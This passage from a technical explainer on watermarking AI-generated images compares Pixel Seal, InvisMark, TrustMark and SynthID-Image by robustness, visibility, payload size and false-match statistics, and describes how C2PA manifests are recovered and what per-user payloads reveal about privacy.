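Lu and colleagues compared both versions with eleven other watermarks on their own benchmark, W-Bench. The table gives results for six of the thirteen. The last five columns show the percentage of marked images in which the verifier still detected the watermark after each kind of edit, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. DWT-DCT is the same kind of method as the one in Stable Diffusion's package.

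| Method | Payload | PSNR | Regenerated by a diffusion model | Instruct-Pix2Pix | UltraEdit, whole image | UltraEdit, one region | Turned into video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWT-DCT | 30 bits | 40.5 dB | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| MBRS | 30 bits | 27.4 dB | 99.5 | 83.5 | 7.5 | 99.6 | 13.6 |
| StegaStamp | 100 bits | 29.7 dB | 91.1 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 98.8 | 30.9 |
| TrustMark | 100 bits | 41.3 dB | 9.2 | 77.7 | 43.5 | 76.6 | 39.6 |
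| VINE-B | 100 bits | 40.5 dB | 91.0 | 96.3 | 80.9 | 99.6 | 25.4 |
| VINE-R | 100 bits | 37.3 dB | 99.7 | 97.5 | 86.9 | 100.0 | 36.3 |

StegaStamp survived the edits well, although its designers trained it for printing. Its noise layer includes strong blur, and its pattern is strong and slowly varying, which also makes it visible. VINE-B survived most of the edits about as well or better, with a much fainter mark.

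VINE-R's training involved Instruct-Pix2Pix but not UltraEdit, so its gain on UltraEdit is better evidence than its score on Instruct-Pix2Pix. None of the watermarks was reliable when a model turned the picture into a video, because the pattern moves or fades as objects and the camera move. The editing models in the benchmark date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current tools.

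SSL, another of the eleven, read more bits correctly than TrustMark after some edits but detected fewer marked images, because its decoder often matched more than 70% of the bits on unmarked images.

### Pixel Seal

Meta published Pixel Seal on 18 December 2025. Souček and colleagues kept HiDDeN's basic structure but changed the loss, the order of training and the treatment of large images.

Designers after HiDDeN added more and more loss terms to keep the mark invisible. TrustMark uses four. Souček and colleagues argue that each of these terms has blind spots, where its value is low but people can easily see the mark. Pixel Seal's loss has only a message term and an adversarial term, with weights of 1.0 and 0.1. The adversary also receives an image with the mark exaggerated, x + β(x' − x), where x is the original image and x' is the watermarked one. A β above 1 makes flaws easier for the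 adversary to find, which pushes the encoder towards a fainter pattern.

An adversary can judge whether a picture looks natural, but it doesn't check that the picture matches the original. That matters little for an AI image whose user never receives the unmarked version, but a photographer would object if the mark altered the photograph. Pixel Seal therefore limits the change directly:

x' = x + α · (w ⊙ JND(x))

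This is the earlier formula, x' = x + αw, with one new factor, JND(x), which stands for "just-noticeable difference". JND(x) is a map computed by a fixed formula. Its values are large at edges, where people rarely notice small changes, and small in flat areas. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

Souček and colleagues tested these choices one at a time. Removing the adversary raised their estimate of the mark's visibility from 0.44 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means that 75% of viewers would notice the difference. Removing the JND map instead raised it to 1.34. Putting a small squared-error term back in made the mark slightly less visible (0.41), but a term ten times larger stopped the model from learning any watermark. Dropping the old image terms therefore made training less fragile, but the mark is hard to see mostly because of the adversary and the JND map.

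The adversary cannot detect a blank watermark, so the encoder can learn to add no mark at all. To avoid this, Pixel Seal trains in three stages. The first uses only the message loss, at a watermark strength of 1.0, which produces a very visible mark that the decoder reads well. The second adds the adversary and gradually lowers the strength to 0.2, and the third continues at that strength. When Souček and colleagues started at the final strength, or used the adversary from the beginning, bit accuracy stayed at 50%. StegaStamp and VINE had also trained for message recovery first and image appearance later.

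**Large images.** The networks work on images of 256 by 256 pixels. To mark a larger picture, most systems shrink it, compute the pattern and enlarge the pattern to fit. The enlarged pattern can spill from an edge into a smooth area, and flaws too small to notice at 256 pixels become visible. The decoder also has to read resized marks, which it was not trained on. Pixel Seal's training includes this resizing, applies the distortions and the adversary to images of up to 768 pixels a side, and computes the JND map at full size.

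This change improved robustness the most. On 100 photographs that were cropped, JPEG-compressed and changed in brightness, a version trained only at 256 pixels had a bit accuracy of 68%, compared with 94% for the full version. The two versions' watermarks were almost equally visible.

The main comparison used 1,000 images of 1280 by 1280 pixels from Meta's own image generator. In the visibility column, lower is better. The last two columns give bit accuracy.

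| Model | Payload | PSNR | Visibility | Geometric edits (such as cropping or rotation) | Crop, brightness and JPEG together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark-P | 100 bits | 49.0 dB | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 bits | 43.3 dB | 1.66 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| InvisMark | 94 bits | 46.6 dB | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 bits | 48.7 dB | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Pixel Seal | 256 bits | 48.9 dB | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

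TrustMark-P and Microsoft's InvisMark were less visible than Pixel Seal by this measure, and InvisMark read a slightly larger share of its bits after the combined edit. But Pixel Seal carries more than twice as many bits and handles geometric edits much better. The visibility score comes from a program that Meta trained on its own user studies, so it is less independent than a new trial with human raters. The comparison does not include VINE or edits by generative models, and it does not show how Pixel Seal would do on W-Bench.

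Souček and colleagues also calculate the odds that an unmarked image would match as many bits by chance, assuming that unmarked images give random bits. For Pixel Seal after the combined edit, the odds are about one in 10⁵⁰. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* includes a small test of this assumption. The decoder matched an average of 50.2% of the bits on 500 unmarked SDXL images and 99.9% on the marked versions, none of which fell below 90.6% after a simulated screenshot. Five hundred images are enough to show that the decoder has no strong bias, but far too few to confirm such small odds.

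Other outside tests of Pixel Seal have been mostly favourable. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried 25 configurations for images, and Pixel Seal at strength 0.15 had the highest combined score. It marked images about seven times as fast as TrustMark-Q, but they warn that it works well only within a narrow range of strengths. Gesny and Giboulot estimated how many payload bits each system could deliver reliably with ideal error correction. Pixel Seal could deliver about 240 of its 256 bits from an unedited image, 224 after JPEG compression at quality 50 and 182 after the contrast was doubled, compared with 225, 209 and 138 for Video Seal. After the image was rotated 90 degrees, Pixel Seal could still deliver 221 bits, while TrustMark could deliver less than one.

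Pixel Seal is part of Meta Seal, which Meta describes as an open-source framework for marking images, video, audio and text. Meta has released the trained networks, so anyone can check a picture for a Pixel Seal payload without Meta's help. Anyone can also write any payload into any picture, as with Stable Diffusion's package. A company that wanted its marks to count as evidence could retrain the same design from new random weights, which should give it its own pattern, and keep the encoder private.

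## Finding the owner from the extracted bits: InvisMark and TrustMark

A decoder returns a string of bits for any image, watermarked or not. A verifier that searches a register for the owner therefore has to know how often an unwatermarked image would match a recorded payload by chance.

### The chance of a false match

Suppose a decoder extracts n bits from an unmarked image, and each bit is as likely to be 0 as 1. All 2ⁿ possible strings are then equally likely. The number of strings that agree with a given payload in exactly k places is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the verifier accepts t or more matching bits, the probability that an unmarked image passes is

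P = [C(n, t) + C(n, t + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

A designer can calculate this without testing any unmarked images, which Souček and colleagues consider a key advantage of embedding a fixed message. The calculation assumes that the bits are random, which is only approximately true for real decoders.

With a 32-bit payload and a threshold of 28 matching bits, 35,960 strings match in exactly 28 places, 4,960 in 29, 496 in 30, 32 in 31 and one in all 32. That makes 41,449 strings out of about 4.3 billion, so the false-match probability P is about 1 in 100,000. This is low enough for a photographer checking whether a picture carries her own payload. But a verifier that searches a register of 100,000 owners runs the test 100,000 times, and should expect about one false match for every unmarked image. Requiring all 32 bits to match would reduce this to one false match per 43,000 unmarked images,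 but then a single misread bit would make the verifier miss the true owner.

With a 100-bit payload and a threshold of 84 matching bits, P is about 1.3 in a trillion. Across a million registered owners, the chance of a false match is about 1.3 in a million per unmarked image, even though 84% is a looser threshold than 28 out of 32 (87.5%).

The table shows how many bits must match if the verifier wants at most one false match per million unmarked images.

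| Payload | Testing one known payload | Searching a million payloads |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 30 (94%) | Impossible |
| 100 bits | 74 (74%) | 85 (85%) |
| 256 bits | 167 (65%) | 184 (72%) |

A 32-bit payload cannot serve a million owners at this standard, because about one unmarked image in 4,300 would match some owner's payload by chance, even if the verifier required a perfect match. With 256 bits, the verifier can still pick one owner out of a million after edits flip 72 of the bits. A long payload can therefore be better evidence than a short one that the decoder reads more accurately. ChunkySeal read 78.9% of its 1,024 bits correctly on small photographs, and would still meet this standard by a wide margin.

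### Tracing an image to one user among many

*Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies how well this works when an AI service gives every user a different payload. When a user registers, the service picks and stores a 64-bit payload for them. To check an image, the verifier compares the extracted bits with every stored payload. If the closest payload matches at least 90% of the bits (58 of 64), the verifier concludes that the service made the image and attributes it to the user with that payload.

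The simulation covered 100,000 users, with 100 watermarked images for each. The images came from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2, and the watermarks were HiDDeN, StegaStamp and PRC, an in-generation method that could be tested only on Stable Diffusion. For unedited images, the verifier attributed more than 94% correctly even for the user with the worst results, and fewer than one user in 1,000 had a rate below 98%. The average stayed close to 100% as the number of users rose from ten to a million. With HiDDeN, attribution stayed accurate under ordinary JPEG compression, but accuracy fell sharply at quality settings below 40.

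The verifier rarely confused one user with another because even the two most similar payloads differed in about 14 of their 64 bits. An image that passes the threshold for its true payload has at most six wrong bits, so it differs from every other user's payload in at least eight, and no other payload can match it better.

A service can increase these distances by choosing payloads carefully. Finding the payload that differs most from all existing ones is computationally very hard, so Jiang and colleagues developed an approximate method that runs when each user registers. After light JPEG compression, it gave better results for the worst-served users than random payloads did. Deriving payloads from a hash of the user's ID works no better than picking them at random.

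The false match rate is harder to judge from this study. Jiang and colleagues found almost no false matches, but they tested only 1,000 unmarked images. With random bits and 100,000 users, the formula gives about one false match per two million unmarked images, which a sample of 1,000 cannot confirm. The images were also only 128 by 128 pixels.

Jiang and colleagues calculated that, for a service with 100 million users, almost all marked images would still be traced to the right account, but false matches would increase. With 64 random bits, about one unmarked image in 2,200 would match a user. Their calculation also allows each bit to favour one value by five percentage points, which raises the upper limit on false matches to about 6%. They measured fewer false matches than their upper limit, but a service of that size would be safer with a longer payload.

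The provider can also search a smaller group. Jiang and colleagues suggest leaving out users the provider has already verified as trustworthy, or using other evidence, such as network addresses, to narrow the list of suspects. They also found that combining the results for several images from the same source by majority vote raised average attribution from 99.8% to 100%.

### InvisMark: a unique identifier in 256 bits

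Comparing the extracted bits with every stored payload is practical within one company, but less so when many companies issue payloads and none has the complete list. The verifier then has to look up an exact identifier, like an account number, and every bit of it must be correct.

*InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a Microsoft watermark built for this purpose. It targets large images because they have more room for faint signals. Like most systems, it computes the residual, the change to each pixel, on a shrunken copy of the image, then enlarges the residual to fit the original. InvisMark takes this approach from TrustMark but also runs the resizing steps during training, as Pixel Seal later did.

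InvisMark also differs from HiDDeN and StegaStamp in how it chooses which distortions to train on. Every 200 training steps, the program tests the decoder against a fixed list of distortions, then trains on the two that cause the most errors until the next test. Xu and colleagues add the distortions only in the last stage of training, because cropping and rotation can prevent the networks from learning if they are added too early.

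Xu and colleagues trained InvisMark on 100,000 images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and tested it on 900 other DALL·E 3 images and 900 photographs. InvisMark's best-known figures, a PSNR of about 51 dB and a bit accuracy above 97%, come from a version with a 100-bit payload. On the same images, TrustMark had a PSNR of 41.9 dB and StegaStamp about 37 dB. InvisMark's bit accuracy stayed above 97% after each of 14 kinds of edit, but the researchers had trained it on the same edits at the same settings. InvisMark did less well on both image quality and robustness in a later comparison that Souček and colleagues ran for Pixel Seal.

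The 256-bit version has a PSNR of about 48 dB. It uses 128 of its bits for a UUID (universally unique identifier), a standard type of number that programs usually generate at random. There are so many possible UUIDs that two companies can issue them independently and expect never to produce the same one. Shorter identifiers need a check for duplicates. If a register gave 100,000 owners random 32-bit payloads without one, at least two owners would probably share a payload.

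The remaining bits are computed from the identifier using a BCH error-correcting code, named after its inventors Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem. The code ensures that any two valid strings, each made of an identifier and its extra bits, differ in many places. A string with a few wrong bits is therefore still closer to the correct string than to any other valid one, and a program can recover the identifier exactly. To correct t errors, a code needs valid strings that differ in at least 2t + 1 places.

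Xu and colleagues report that the decoder recovered the whole identifier from 100% of unedited images, and from 100% of images after several kinds of edit. The lowest rates were 92.7%, for AI-generated images after JPEG compression, and 95.2%, for photographs after cropping and resizing. In the JPEG test the decoder read 97.7% of the bits correctly, or about six errors per image on average. A standard BCH code of this size can correct 18 errors, so if the errors had been spread evenly, the decoder would have recovered the identifier from almost every image. It failed on about 7%, which suggests that the errors are concentrated in a minority of images.

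Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the mark is occasionally visible in large uniform areas such as a clear blue sky. They suggest storing a fingerprint of the image in part of a long payload, so that a program could reject some wrong matches without contacting a register.

### TrustMark: one residual for any image size

Adobe uses TrustMark in its own provenance system. Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse (2023), in *TrustMark*, designed it for creative work, where images are often much larger than the few hundred pixels that earlier watermarking networks handled. Its networks also work on small pictures, of 256 by 256 pixels, but the following calculation adapts them to any size:

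y = x + up(E(down(x), m) − down(x))

Here x is the original picture, m is the payload, E is the encoder and y is the marked picture. The function down shrinks a picture to 256 by 256 pixels, and up enlarges it to the original size. The encoder marks the small copy, and the program subtracts the unmarked small copy from the result to get the residual. It then enlarges the residual and adds it to the original.

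The program keeps the original's fine detail and adds a smooth, faint pattern on top. It never enlarges the small picture, which would blur the final image. When Bui and colleagues tested the same photographs at sizes from 20% to 100% of the original, average PSNR varied by only about 0.02 dB. The method needs no retraining and works with other watermarks, so later systems could copy it.

Resizing a very long or narrow picture to a square distorts the watermark pattern too much, so TrustMark marks only a square in the centre if one side is more than twice as long as the other. In a 1000 by 200 pixel picture, for example, only the middle 200 by 200 pixels carry the mark, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Configuring TrustMark*. The Initiative is a group that Adobe founded to promote Content Credentials.

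In tests by Bui and colleagues on one set of photographs, TrustMark's Q variant, which favours image quality, had a PSNR of 43.3 dB and read 95% of its bits correctly after a random mixture of edits. The B variant had a PSNR of 41.5 dB and read 97% of its bits correctly. Lengthening B's payload from 32 to 200 bits reduced PSNR by 7.5 dB and bit accuracy by 11 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues got worse results for TrustMark than Bui and colleagues did. They measured 73.5% bit accuracy for the Q variant on AI-generated images after rotations of up to ten degrees, and 65.1% after adding strong noise. In Bui and colleagues' tests, the rival system StegaStamp read only 85% to 89% of its bits from unedited images, but Xu and colleagues retrained it and got 99.8%. Developers may not get the best performance from competing systems that they train and run themselves.

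PSNR comparisons between these systems can also mislead. The Initiative warns that squeezing the mark into the centre of the picture can raise PSNR by 5 to 10 dB. Fewer pixels change, so the average difference falls, but the mark becomes easier to see. InvisMark surrounds its message with blank padding before embedding it, which may explain part of its lead in PSNR.

### How TrustMark corrects errors

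TrustMark's payload has 100 bits, and the user chooses how many to use for error correction. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes four modes, each of which uses 96 bits for the identifier and its BCH code. The decoder automatically detects which mode the encoder used. The last column of the table gives the probability that a random 96-bit string is close enough to a valid one for the code to "correct" it into an identifier.

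| Mode | Identifier | Code bits | Errors it can correct | Random strings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCH_SUPER | 40 bits | 56 | 8 | 1 in 500,000 |
| BCH_5 (default) | 61 bits | 35 | 5 | 1 in 530 |
| BCH_4 | 68 bits | 28 | 4 | 1 in 77 |
| BCH_3 | 75 bits | 21 | 3 | 1 in 14 |

A longer identifier leaves fewer bits for the error-correcting code, so valid strings lie closer together and random bits are more likely to resemble one. Kazempourradi and colleagues found this problem in TrustMark, whose error-correcting detector reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. They recommend that a verifier test for the payload it expects instead of trusting the detector's report that some payload is present.

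These false alarms matter most if software tells a viewer that an image is watermarked before looking up the identifier, because the look-up would almost always find no matching record. An unmarked image that passes the detector yields an essentially random identifier, and 61 bits allow about 2.3 quintillion identifiers. Even if a register holds a billion records, the chance that a random identifier matches one of them is less than one in two billion.

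The number of errors the code can correct also limits what the decoder can recover. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark FAQ* argues that the Q variant reads over 96% of its bits correctly after severe edits, leaving about four errors, which the code can repair. But some images have more errors than this average, and the decoder cannot recover their identifiers. Bui and colleagues did not apply error correction in their published tests, so their figures do not show how often this happens.

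### One image through the register

Content Credentials depend on a signed record, which C2PA calls a manifest. The manifest can be linked to the picture in two ways. A hard binding is a cryptographic link to the exact contents of the file, and it breaks if anyone re-encodes the file. A soft binding is a watermark or a fingerprint that software can still find in an altered copy. Content Credentials that use both a watermark and a fingerprint to recover a lost manifest are called durable Content Credentials.

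Suppose that the service in the lighthouse example uses TrustMark in its default mode. It first creates a random 61-bit identifier for the new picture. Before using the identifier, the service should check that its register doesn't already contain it. Among a billion random 61-bit identifiers, the chance that at least two match is about one in five. In the 40-bit mode, the chance is similar with fewer than a million identifiers.

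The service then embeds the identifier in the picture and computes a fingerprint of the marked version. The order matters because the mark changes the pixels, which can change the fingerprint. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that for 62% of images, embedding a watermark changed an open fingerprint called ISCC so much that it no longer matched the fingerprint of the unmarked original.

Next, the service writes the manifest. It can include the tool that made the picture, the date, the name of the watermarking method, the identifier, the fingerprint and possibly the customer's name. The service signs the manifest after embedding the watermark, because any later change to the pixels would break the hard binding. It attaches the manifest to the file and stores a copy, which the later steps require, in an online database that C2PA calls a manifest repository.

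When a reader finds a compressed, reposted copy that has lost its manifest, the reader's software has to choose the right decoder. The picture doesn't show which company marked it, and even TrustMark's own variants cannot read one another's marks. C2PA publishes a list of approved methods. It added TrustMark's Q and C variants in May 2024, the P variant in February 2025 and InvisMark in October 2025. By September 2026 the list had 53 entries, 44 of them watermarks, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. Trying dozens of decoders on every picture would be slow, and some of them are proprietary. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* proposes adding a second watermark that anyone can read, used only to identify the main watermark's method.

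The TrustMark decoder extracts 100 bits from the lighthouse picture. Compression has probably changed a few of them. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that x86 and ARM processors converted an image's colours slightly differently before decoding, which can also change some bits. If no more than five of the 96 protected bits are wrong, the error-correcting code restores the 61-bit identifier exactly.

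The software can then look up the manifest by sending the picture and the extracted identifier to Adobe's Content Credentials Cloud, according to Adobe's documentation, *CAI Soft binding resolution API*. The service returns the manifest's ID and the address of the server that holds it, and the software downloads the manifest from there.

Finally, the software checks that the manifest belongs to this picture. It can confirm that the signature is valid and that the signed identifier matches the one it extracted. It should also compute a fingerprint of the reposted copy and compare it with the one in the manifest, because somebody could have copied the watermark from another image. C2PA recommends this comparison, as do Xu and colleagues. If all the checks pass, the reader sees the information that the service signed. The C2PA specification doesn't allow a watermark to serve as a hard binding,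 so the recovered manifest shows where the picture came from, but not that every pixel is unchanged.

Bui and colleagues used the watermark to recover the manifest of a picture uploaded to X, but one demonstration doesn't show how often the process works. Kazempourradi and colleagues provide a better estimate, having applied the same set of alterations to images that had both a watermark and a registered fingerprint. At least one of the two methods succeeded for 69% of the altered copies. Fingerprints helped when the watermark was unreadable, so using both is worthwhile, but neither method could trace the remaining 31%.

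### Who keeps the register

Somebody has to maintain the repository for as long as people may want to check the picture. Adobe runs one for its own users. C2PA expects news organisations, makers of editing tools and watermarking companies to run others. It gives the example of a company that keeps a private repository for pictures in its own production process. A creator may store the manifest in one repository or in several.

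The reader's software needs to know where to look for the manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes putting a short code next to the identifier in the payload to indicate where the manifest is stored. C2PA also describes a directory service that links each watermark to the repositories that hold its manifest. Entries in the official list of methods can include the address of a look-up service, but most, including those for TrustMark and InvisMark, do not. An entry for Pixel Seal, submitted by the company AIWatermark, includes one.

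If a repository closes, the identifiers in its pictures no longer lead to anything. C2PA's interface has different error codes for a manifest that doesn't exist and a service that has failed, but a server that has disappeared returns neither, so the reader's software may not be able to tell whether the picture was ever registered.

Signed manifests make recovery easier than an ordinary customer database would. The signature shows who issued the manifest and that nobody has changed it since, wherever the copy was kept. A creator who saved the manifest could register it with another repository, and readers would not have to trust the new operator about its contents. Software would still need to find the new repository, though, and the old payload may point to the one that closed.

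An owner who kept a record of the payload and still has a working decoder can run the matching test from the start of this section without a register. A match would show that the picture carries those bits, but the only evidence that the bits belonged to the owner would be the owner's own records, unless someone independent had dated or witnessed them.

The register also has to be up to date. The Content Authenticity Initiative explains that applying TrustMark to an image that already has one overwrites the earlier identifier. A look-up then leads to the manifest of the person who marked the image most recently. The original creator appears only if the new manifest refers to the earlier one, which C2PA allows.

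### What a payload reveals about a user

The Content Authenticity Initiative says TrustMark does not track users because it embeds only a generic identifier. That is true of the software, but privacy also depends on how the operator assigns identifiers.

If each picture has its own unrelated identifier, an outsider cannot tell from the watermarks that two pictures came from the same account. If each user has one payload, as in the design that Jiang and colleagues tested, the payload works as a pseudonym. Anyone with the decoder could collect all the pictures that carry it, including those the user posted anonymously. A single picture posted under the user's real name would then identify them as the source of all the others. TrustMark's decoder is public, so a per-user payload would be a particularly poor choice there.

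Jiang and colleagues propose that only the service, or an authority it appoints, should be able to verify per-user payloads. This protects users from the public but not from the service, which could still trace every picture to an account. A service that gives each picture its own identifier could do the same if it records which account ordered the picture. With separate identifiers, though, an outsider would need access to those records to link a user's pictures.

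Looking up a picture can also reveal something about the person who checks it. Adobe's documented procedure sends Adobe the image file itself to compute a fingerprint, so Adobe learns which picture the person is checking. C2PA's interface also defines a request that contains only the extracted identifier and the name of the watermarking method, which lets an operator find the manifest without receiving the person's copy of the picture.

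## Google's SynthID-Image: design, tests and decision rule

TrustMark and InvisMark recognise a marked image by reading its payload. The decoder in Google's SynthID-Image also gives every image a score, and a statistical rule uses the score to decide whether the image is marked. Google announced the system in August 2023. Gowal and colleagues, who built it at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, described its design in October 2025 and published tests of SynthID-O, a version Google supplies to partner companies. Google's own products may use a different version, so the results may not apply to them exactly.

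### Why Google marks finished images

Google generates images with several models and keeps replacing them. With in-generation watermarks, each new model would need its own mark, and anyone checking an image would have to run many detectors or train one that recognises all the marks. A separate encoder applied after generation can mark the output of any model, including future ones, and the payload can record which model or customer an image came from. Google can also supply the encoder to another company without changing either company's image model.

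Detecting a watermark added after generation can also take less computation than detecting one added during it. If an in-generation scheme hides its pattern in a diffusion model's starting noise, a verifier may have to run the model's process backwards to recover that noise. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to run several orders of magnitude more often than encoders, so they give more weight to the computation needed to read a mark than to write one. They also describe running decoders in sequence, starting with fast but less robust ones.

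A post-processing mark is also easier to test, because researchers can compare the same picture with and without it. With an in-generation mark, there is usually no unmarked version to compare, so any loss of quality is hard to separate from the image model's own flaws. In-generation marks can also make a model's pictures less varied, which Gowal and colleagues consider extremely difficult to test for.

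DeepMind acknowledges two main drawbacks of watermarking images after generation. Adding a pattern to a finished image always changes it, whereas some in-generation schemes lose no quality. Watermarking afterwards also takes extra time, because the encoder cannot start until the image is complete. DeepMind aims to add less than 10% to generation time.

Cao and colleagues, whose survey classes SynthID as an in-generation watermark, argue that marks added after generation are less robust. They say such marks are vulnerable to geometric changes and other manipulations because the image model plays no part in creating them. They also say the marks have no connection with the picture's content because they ignore the model's internal representations of it. This second argument applies only partly to SynthID, whose encoder computes a different pattern for each picture. Gowal and colleagues train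 the encoder so that a pattern taken from one image is unlikely to work on another. DeepMind's benchmark provides some measurements of how well the mark survives geometric changes.

### The training objective

SynthID-Image trains an encoder E and a decoder D together, as HiDDeN does. Gowal and colleagues state the goal as a minimisation problem. Over many images x and many ordinary edits τ, such as crops or compression, training should find the E and D that minimise the average of

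ℓ(D(τ(E(x))), +1) + ℓ(D(τ(x)), −1)

subject to d(x, E(x)) ≤ ε

The function ℓ measures how wrong the decoder's output is. In the first term, the encoder marks the picture, an edit alters it, and the decoder should output +1, for marked. In the second term, the same edit alters the unmarked picture, and the decoder should output −1. Without the second term, a decoder that labeled every picture as marked would have a perfect score.

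The last line limits the visible change. The function d measures how different two images look to a person, and ε is the largest difference the designer will accept. A larger ε makes the mark more robust and easier to see. HiDDeN instead adds the image difference to the loss with a fixed weight, so it can accept a more visible change in return for a better reading. DeepMind's formula doesn't allow a difference above ε, even if it would improve the reading.

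Nobody can calculate this ideal version exactly. Its ℓ would be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but a loss that changes only in jumps gives training no useful gradient. Gowal and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation such as cross-entropy, which rises steadily as the decoder assigns more confidence to a wrong answer. After training, they set the score threshold for detecting a watermark to meet a target false positive rate. No formula for d reliably matches what people see, so they balance visibility against robustness with several losses and then check the result with human raters.

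The formula also assumes that marked and unmarked pictures are of the same kind and go through the same edits. In use, marked pictures come from AI models and many unmarked ones are photographs. Gowal and colleagues accept that this assumption makes the training less than ideal for any particular image model. They chose it so that the system would work with future models, and they correct for the difference when they set the threshold.

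### Why presence and payload are separate tasks

The payload has its own objective. For random payloads m, training minimises the average of

ℓ(D(τ(E(x, m))), m)

under the same limit on visible change. Here D returns the payload's bits, and the loss measures how far they are from m. This objective contains no unmarked pictures, so the decoder never learns what to do with one.

A system that has only a payload must count matching bits against an expected payload or a register of payloads. SynthID serves many models and companies, each with its own payloads, and a verifier who only wants to know whether an image carries the mark may have no list of them. The presence score works without such a list. The verifier can also skip the payload unless the presence score makes it relevant, and Google can use the bits for whatever purpose a partner needs. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining SynthID*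 that a file can also be detected as marked when its payload is too damaged to read.

The separate presence score also detects more marks than payload matching does. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O with both methods on heavily edited photographs, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With several edits chained at their harshest settings, the presence score detected 98% of the marks and payload matching detected about 92%. The gain was larger for Meta's Watermark Anything, which also has its own detection score. Across all the edits at their harshest settings, that score detected 83% of its marks and matching detected about 70%.

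### The quality study

In the first of its two invisibility tests, used during development, DeepMind has team members compare a marked and an unmarked copy of the same picture and try to pick the marked one. The target is for them to be right between 40% and 60% of the time. A team that was right 60% of the time would be seeing the mark in about a fifth of the pairs and guessing at the rest. The test is still strict, because the team can zoom in, knows what its patterns look like and includes pictures that are hard to mark.

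For the published comparison, Gowal and colleagues showed outside raters one image at a time, as an ordinary user would see it, and asked them to look for visible flaws. Google's Imagen 2 had generated the 1,000 images, each 1536 by 1536 pixels, from 250 prompts in 25 categories, including logos, pixel art, pencil drawings and blurred photographs. For each watermarking system, they collected 10,000 ratings, half on watermarked images and half on unmarked ones. They also mixed in ten images with obvious flaws and discarded the ratings of anyone who caught fewer than 70% of these.

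Image models leave flaws of their own, so the measure is how much more often raters report flaws in marked pictures than in unmarked ones. If they report flaws in 25% of marked pictures and 20% of unmarked ones, the watermark has visibly damaged at least 5% of the pictures. SynthID-O had the smallest difference, followed by Video Seal 1.0, InvisMark and Watermark Anything, and StegaStamp had the largest. The automatic measures gave a different order. Video Seal 0.0, an early release of Meta's system, and TrustMark-Q scored well on them but poorly with people. In a separate test, trained raters compared nearly identical pairs side by side, and SynthID was the only system whose mark they could not pick out reliably.

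DeepMind calls a mark invisible if the study finds no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked pictures. With 5,000 ratings on each side, a difference of about one percentage point can easily arise by chance, so a mark that spoiled one picture in a hundred could pass. A service that produces millions of pictures would then spoil tens of thousands of them.

Slow gradients, black-and-white images and logos with a few flat colours are hard to mark because a faint pattern is easier to see in them, and standard collections of test photographs contain few such images. Gowal and colleagues say that a provider can leave them unmarked, for example when they are nearly uniform, and that this improves the balance between quality and robustness for all other images. Small AI edits to a photograph can also go unmarked. According to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine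 in Magic Editor* (2025), a change such as recolouring a small flower in the background may be too small to label and detect. In all these cases, a negative result is weak evidence that Google's tools were not used.

### Thirty kinds of edit

Gowal and colleagues tested robustness on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, because they consider realistic pictures the most likely source of misinformation. They resized the photographs to 512 by 512 pixels and applied 30 kinds of edit in six groups: colour changes, noise, overlays such as text and logos, quality loss such as JPEG compression, spatial changes such as crops, flips and rotations, and combinations of edits. They chose edits that anyone can make with a phone or a social media app and adjusted the strengths so that the picture stayed presentable and kept its meaning.

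Gowal and colleagues used a single threshold per system for all the edits, because whoever checks a picture doesn't know how it was edited and can't adjust the threshold to suit. They set each threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked photographs were wrongly detected as watermarked, averaged over the edits at their harshest settings. They say earlier papers often adjusted the threshold for each edit, which made the results look better than any deployed system could achieve.

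The table shows the percentage of marked photographs that each system detected. In the "random" column, the strength of each edit varied within its range, and in the other three, each edit was at its most severe. Where tied scores gave a rival system a narrow range of results, the table shows the top of that range.

| System | Payload | All edits, random strength | All edits, harshest | Spatial edits, harshest | Combined edits, harshest |
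|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 bits | 99.98 | 99.72 | 99.97 | 98.06 |
| Watermark Anything | 32 bits | 90.62 | 83.37 | 76.04 | 55.96 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 bits | 88.87 | 76.89 | 51.86 | 31.38 |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 bits | 79.02 | 68.87 | 25.92 | 21.72 |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 bits | 78.91 | 61.91 | 39.32 | 29.05 |
| StegaStamp | 100 bits | 72.57 | 66.79 | 15.87 | 27.83 |
| InvisMark | 100 bits | 70.41 | 60.53 | 50.13 | 7.89 |
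| TrustMark-P | 100 bits | 66.74 | 54.68 | 25.17 | 4.76 |

On unedited pictures, every system detected at least 99.9% of its marks, so the differences come from the edits. Out of 10,000 pictures edited at random strength, SynthID-O would miss about two and Watermark Anything about 940. At the harshest settings, SynthID-O would miss about 28 and Watermark Anything about 1,660.

StegaStamp detected 100% of its marks after added noise and after loss of quality, slightly more than SynthID-O, but its strong, visible pattern did little to help detection once a spatial edit had moved it.

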